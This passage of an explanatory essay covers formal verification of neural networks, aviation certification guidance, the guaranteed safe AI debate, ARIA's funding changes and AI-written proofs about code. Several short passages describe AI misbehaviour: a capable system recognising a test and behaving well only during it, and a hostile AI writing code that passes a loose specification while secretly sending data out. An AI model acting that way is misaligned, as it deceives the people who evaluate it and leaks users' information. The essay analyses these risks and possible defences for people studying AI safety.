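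As with the traffic lights, most of those pictures will also lie outside every certified region, and they can show very different conditions. Paul and colleagues report results for networks trained on pictures of one simulated runway. A network trained only on afternoon pictures had a mean squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon pictures and 69 on night ones. Training on all conditions reduced the night error to 16, still about four times the error in the worst daytime condition. Certifying every afternoon picture for small camera movements would not have revealed the high error at night.

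The network in that example is tiny and takes only 128 numbers as input. Its creators cropped and shrank the camera pictures so they could analyse it with a verifier. A proof about those 128 numbers doesn't cover the program that produces them, so engineers have to check that program separately.

Whether an error leads to a crash also depends on the rest of the aircraft. The hypothetical system has three cameras, each with its own network, and a computer that combines their estimates. If all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row, the computer must announce a failure. This design can catch some errors, but if low sun causes the same error in all three networks, their estimates will agree and the computer will give no warning.

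Paul and colleagues also distinguish failures of robustness from inputs unlike the training data. When a picture is unlike the training data, a filter blocks it and the network gives no estimate. That is safer than an unreliable estimate, but losing the estimates from all three cameras could still be catastrophic. A robustness proof helps only with failures of robustness.

A pilot adds another layer of protection, but its value is easy to overestimate. If a network is wrong on one landing in 1,000 and the pilot misses one in 1,000 of its errors, the two together fail once in a million landings only if their mistakes are independent. Fog that confuses the network will probably also make its error harder for the pilot to notice. With the runway-visibility classifier, a false "not visible" might cause an unnecessary go-around, while a false "visible" is dangerous mainly if the pilot trusts it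 over the view from the window. The same certified share can therefore correspond to very different risks.

The proofs still have some value. Paul and colleagues hold that engineers cannot establish safety by analysing a network in isolation, but their safety argument uses robustness as one piece of evidence. Engineers have to link this evidence to a requirement, and the requirement to a hazard.

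### Attempts to bring specifications closer to reality

Verifying robustness to camera movement is a good attempt to narrow the gap, because aircraft cameras do move. However, the benchmark tests vary one kind of movement at a time, and a gust of wind can cause several at once. Snow and lens flare are even harder to handle because no simple formula describes how they change a picture.

Lomuscio's latent-space specifications are meant for changes that have no such formula. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications* (2023), Harleen Hanspal and Lomuscio add an encoding component to the network so the verifier can work with ranges of latent codes. Durand and colleagues call the approach very efficient but point out that it modifies the network. The proof applies to the modified network, so engineers would need to install that version.

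The guarantee also depends on the quality of the generative model. If the model has learned from pictures of dry runways, it may have no code for a wet one, in which case the proof won't cover wet runways. The model may also produce unrealistic pictures, so a network could fail certification because of a scene that no camera will record. Checking the model against real pictures raises the same coverage problem that verification was meant to solve.

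These difficulties raise the question of whether proofs about pixel noise are worth having, which Mangal, Leino and colleagues address in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). ℓp robustness means robustness to pixel changes of limited size. They accept that the practical impact of this research is unclear. Critics of the research add that small pixel changes leave out most of the ways images change in the real world.

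Mangal and colleagues still conclude that the work is worthwhile. They regard resistance to small pixel changes as a minimum requirement where security matters, and they argue that proofs can end the cycle of new attacks defeating new defences. They also doubt that accuracy and certified robustness are fundamentally in conflict.

The argument about attacks is strong for a spam filter or a face-recognition gate, but weaker for a runway camera that few people would try to fool. The minimum-requirement argument seems right, as long as meeting the minimum isn't treated as sufficient. Some of the networks in the camera-motion tests had been trained to resist pixel attacks, but most of the images tested on them still failed certification for pitch and yaw. The CIFAR-10 classifiers that Kaulen trained lost a lot of accuracy in exchange for their guarantees. This trade-off may not be fundamental,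 but current methods haven't eliminated it.

### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance on these methods. In its March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable across its whole operational design domain and robust in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. It calls formal methods "promising" for showing robustness but adds that they "appear to be limited to local evaluations". It also suggests using them to find inputs that fool the network, which developers can then add to the training data.

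Engineers usually convert a trained network into another format before installing it on an aircraft, and they must show that the conversion has not damaged its properties. EASA uses its firmest wording for this separate task, which it expects to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. EASA describes the paper as early guidance, not definitive rules.

A joint project with Collins Aerospace gave some support to this use of proofs. EASA reports that formal methods helped assess the stability and robustness of a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. Maintenance staff use these estimates on the ground, so a mistake is less immediately dangerous than one during landing.

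The agency has since moved towards formal rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a new version of the concept paper for comment, which also covers advanced automation in which a human may not be present. EASA (2026) suggests, in a paper for a conference that September, that authorities ask whether an applicant's evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Robustness proofs around selected pictures could supply part of that evidence.

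The FAA works more from individual cases. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the two regulators from industry's point of view. The FAA agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. More generally, it expects evidence on several characteristics of the finished model, including its expected error and its sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input does. A verifier can prove a limit on sensitivity near chosen inputs. The FAA also worries that a planned industry standard emphasises the development process too much and the finished product too little, a concern that should favour methods that analyse the network itself.

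That standard is ED-324, also known as ARP6983, which European and American standards bodies are writing together. An episode of EUROCAE's video series *AI in Aviation* (2025) covers the use of formal methods in the draft. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development.

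Aviation grades components by the harm their failure could cause, with level A for catastrophic failures. The draft standard goes no higher than level C, and according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first refuse machine learning in level A and B components. The runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues describe would be level A. Proofs of robustness are therefore likely to enter aviation first through advisory and maintenance tools, where mistakes do the least harm.

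## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI and where Lomuscio's work stands

A robustness proof does not establish whether a wrong output would hurt anyone, so engineers have to work that out separately. Some AI researchers want the proof to cover this step too. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to give quantitative safety guarantees, derived from a mathematical model of the world the system acts in. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, who was lead author of the early paper on fragile image classifiers.

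Like Lomuscio, they start from the limits of testing. They accept that a million miles of safe driving is evidence about a car's failure rate, but only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars. They also worry that a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during the test, a concern that Lomuscio's abstracts don't mention.

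### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't. In simplified form, the result reads:

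P(harm, if the system acts in world model W) ≤ p,

where p is the risk that society has agreed to accept. For the car at the traffic light, W would have to cover braking distances on wet roads, the behaviour of other drivers and how often the camera misreads a light.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through black-box simulators, to models formally derived from the laws of physics. They grade verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom, and count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees.

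A gatekeeper, a program that stands between the AI and the world, can let through only plans that come with a valid proof. The proof need not cover the AI's internal workings, so the AI that drafted the plan can be any size and remain a black box. This avoids the limits on network size seen in the verification competitions, but the guarantee then depends on the world model.

A footnote in the paper shows how errors in that model weaken the result. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9% after 1,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours, and by then the bound has fallen to 37%. Engineers have to estimate ε from data or judgement, so part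 of the evidence is still empirical.

### Lomuscio's work in the same terms

Lomuscio seems to have made no public statement about guaranteed safe AI, and he is not an author of the paper. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, runs a £59 million programme that grew out of the same ideas. Lomuscio does not lead any of the 22 theory projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The comparison below is therefore based on the content of his work and does not attribute a position to him.

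| | Guaranteed safe AI | Lomuscio's robustness proofs |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How the system's actions change the world | None; a perturbation set describes how the input may vary |
| Specification | Which effects are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm | The output stays the same, or within set limits |
| Verifier | Checks a system, plan or program against the world model | Analyses a trained network over the whole perturbation set |
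| Systems | Self-driving cars, power grids, DNA synthesis, very capable AI | Mostly image classifiers and other small networks |
| Harms | Accidents, misuse and loss of human control | Wrong outputs after limited changes to the input |

The perturbation set takes the place of the world model, but it describes how the world might change the picture, not how the system's output might change the world. In the traffic light example, Lomuscio's proof covers only the label "red". A guaranteed safe proof would also have to cover the brakes, the wet road and the lorry behind. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that without a world model one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs. On their scales, a sound network verifier would reach level 9, but it would have a hand-written specification of a limited property and almost no world model.

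Some of his group's work goes further. The camera-motion proofs include a small part of the world, the geometry of a camera and a flat scene, and the research on multi-agent systems checks agents together with their environment.

The two lines of research also meet in the verification of neural controllers. A direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, so Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the ARIA programme's revised thesis, suggests looking for a certificate that is easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

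V(next state) < V(current state).

If the grid's deviation x from its target halves at each step, V(x) = x² works, because it falls to a quarter of its previous value. For complicated systems, engineers can train a second network to serve as V. Someone then has to check that the inequality holds for every state in a region, which is the kind of check that network verifiers perform.

### Objections to the world model

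Formal verification deduces conclusions from completely stated rules. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no such complete rules, and that a proof would also need accurate data about the starting state of the relevant part of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed, but nobody proved that it would land safely or that no transistor would fail.

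Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal and now directs the ARIA programme, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be correct without being exact. It needs to be a sound overapproximation, which allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for much that couldn't. A model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. Missing data about the starting state then widens the range but doesn't invalidate the proof. She would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events and switches to a simpler backup controller when they diverge.

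This answers Dickson in principle, but a sound model can still be too loose to prove anything useful. If the model lets every other driver do anything physically possible, no moving car can satisfy a rule against collisions. One commenter under Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible, but that has to be settled case by case. The commenter also says that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This seems unfair, since the guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks that. Ammann limits the approach to areas with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains, and she rules out chatbots.

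Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the ARIA programme, disputes this. The paper's definition supports him, because it allows a limit on the probability of failure.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, holds that a complex system without a safety proof is probably unsafe, because powerful AI will find its weaknesses. He thinks engineers should design systems so that they can be verified. He also argues that known physics completely covers everyday phenomena. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells that can only be learned by observation. Dickson therefore seems to be right, at least about biology.

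Hatfield-Dodds thinks that a world model only moves the difficulty, because developers then have to argue that the model matches reality instead of arguing directly that the AI is safe. He would rather they spent the time listing specific threats and examining each one. His example is a proposal by Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark that DNA synthesis machines should have to verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

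Omohundro replies that they meant something much simpler. A biosafety board, for instance, would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. That looks feasible, because the board handles the biology and the machine only has to compare sequences. However, the example in the 2024 paper is more demanding, because the AI has to reject any sequence that could help to make pathogens or toxic chemicals, using a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

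Ammann defends a version of this harder task. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would model how each of its proteins interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair lets the virus in. She accepts that this test would also block some useful gene therapies, and that the wider defence system she would build on it is too hard for now. Her test covers only viruses, while the paper's example also includes toxic chemicals. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore still holds against the more ambitious version, though not against the list of permitted sequences.

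Ammann replies more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can challenge an assumption they can read, though the assumption may still be false.

Specifications raise a similar problem. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young argues that any specification of a concept like harm must be incomplete. He also reports that even simplified forms of self-verification by AI are NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. This need not prevent verification in practice, since verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard in the worst case, and the best tools still settle most competition tasks.

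### Which objections reach Lomuscio

Most of these objections don't apply to Lomuscio's proofs because the proofs claim much less. A trained network is a fully specified set of rules, and the verifier has all of its weights, so Dickson's point about missing rules and starting data doesn't affect a proof about pixel noise. The requirement that a label stays "red" can also be stated without defining harm.

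The objections apply again when someone uses the proof to argue that a car or an aircraft is safe, as the last premise of Lomuscio's argument requires. Hatfield-Dodds's question then becomes whether the camera's pictures will fall inside the perturbation set. Better specifications help, but they rely on more assumptions about the world, such as the assumption in the camera-motion proofs that the scene is flat.

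Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular system. The question also applies to Lomuscio's proofs, because engineers often convert or compress a network before installing it.

### ARIA's change of direction

In early 2024, ARIA published the original thesis for a programme directed by David Dalrymple. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

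ARIA confirmed in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that it had stopped the competition for a dedicated machine-learning team, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explains there that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

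The revised thesis of May 2026 redirects the £18 million to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It also scales back the political aim. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient.

ARIA has also dropped its planned second call for physical applications, though existing projects will run to completion. According to its current *Safeguarded AI* page, £22 million now goes to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. ARIA says this is because AI advanced faster than it had projected, which disproved the hypothesis that dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available.

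None of these reasons implies that world models are infeasible, and physical systems remain a later goal. Still, the new funding is going to software, where the critics' objections are weakest because software has complete rules. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software. Ammann's view is also close to the critics'. She writes that, as AI takes over the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check with particular care.

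### Proofs about code that AI writes

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes that developers stop deploying their most powerful networks directly. The networks would instead discover useful algorithms and write them out as ordinary programs. In this process, which he calls vericoding, a person writes the specification, the AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a checker verifies the proof. He says the checker needs only about 300 lines of Python.

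Because the checker tests each proof, nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates while writing a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. These figures already look out of date. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Dickson had expected AI to help with proving but thought the models and specifications would be harder, and a proof of Fermat's theorem needs no model of the physical world.

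The largest demonstration on everyday software is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing project, which feeds programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether they crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the libraries' test entry points and every input under 64 MB.

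This is the same step from testing to proving that Lomuscio wants for neural networks. A fuzzing test already checks a simple specification, that the program should not crash, but only on a sample of the inputs. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. During this work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

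The guarantees have limits similar to those of robustness proofs. They apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors in a simplified model of Linux, so they don't automatically cover the same library compiled for a phone with a different chip. A program that never crashes can also still give wrong answers, just as a robust classifier can be consistently wrong.

These proofs also don't verify Claude. If P is the program and S the specification, the theorem has the form:

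for every permitted input x, S(x, P(x)) holds.

The theorem does not refer to the network that wrote P, and it would still be true if a person had written P. It gives no information about what the network will write next or how the network will behave when answering questions or operating a computer.

The checker protects users from a bad program only if the program violates the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. So would one that sorts correctly but secretly sends the list to a stranger. An unreliable or hostile AI could exploit such gaps.

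Ammann proposes a partial defence against hidden effects. The AI would also have to prove that its solution is the only one that meets the specification. It could then convey at most one bit of information, by giving the solution or withholding it. This suits problems with a single answer, but many different programs usually meet the same specification, so her weaker alternative of limiting how much choice the AI has seems more realistic for code.

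Vericoding can't replace every network either. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. For example, nobody knows how to write a formula that is true of all pictures that show a red light and no others, so the AI would have no complete specification to prove its program against. Engineers could verify the program that applies the brakes, but a neural network would probably still read the light, and they would still need methods like Lomuscio's to examine the network.
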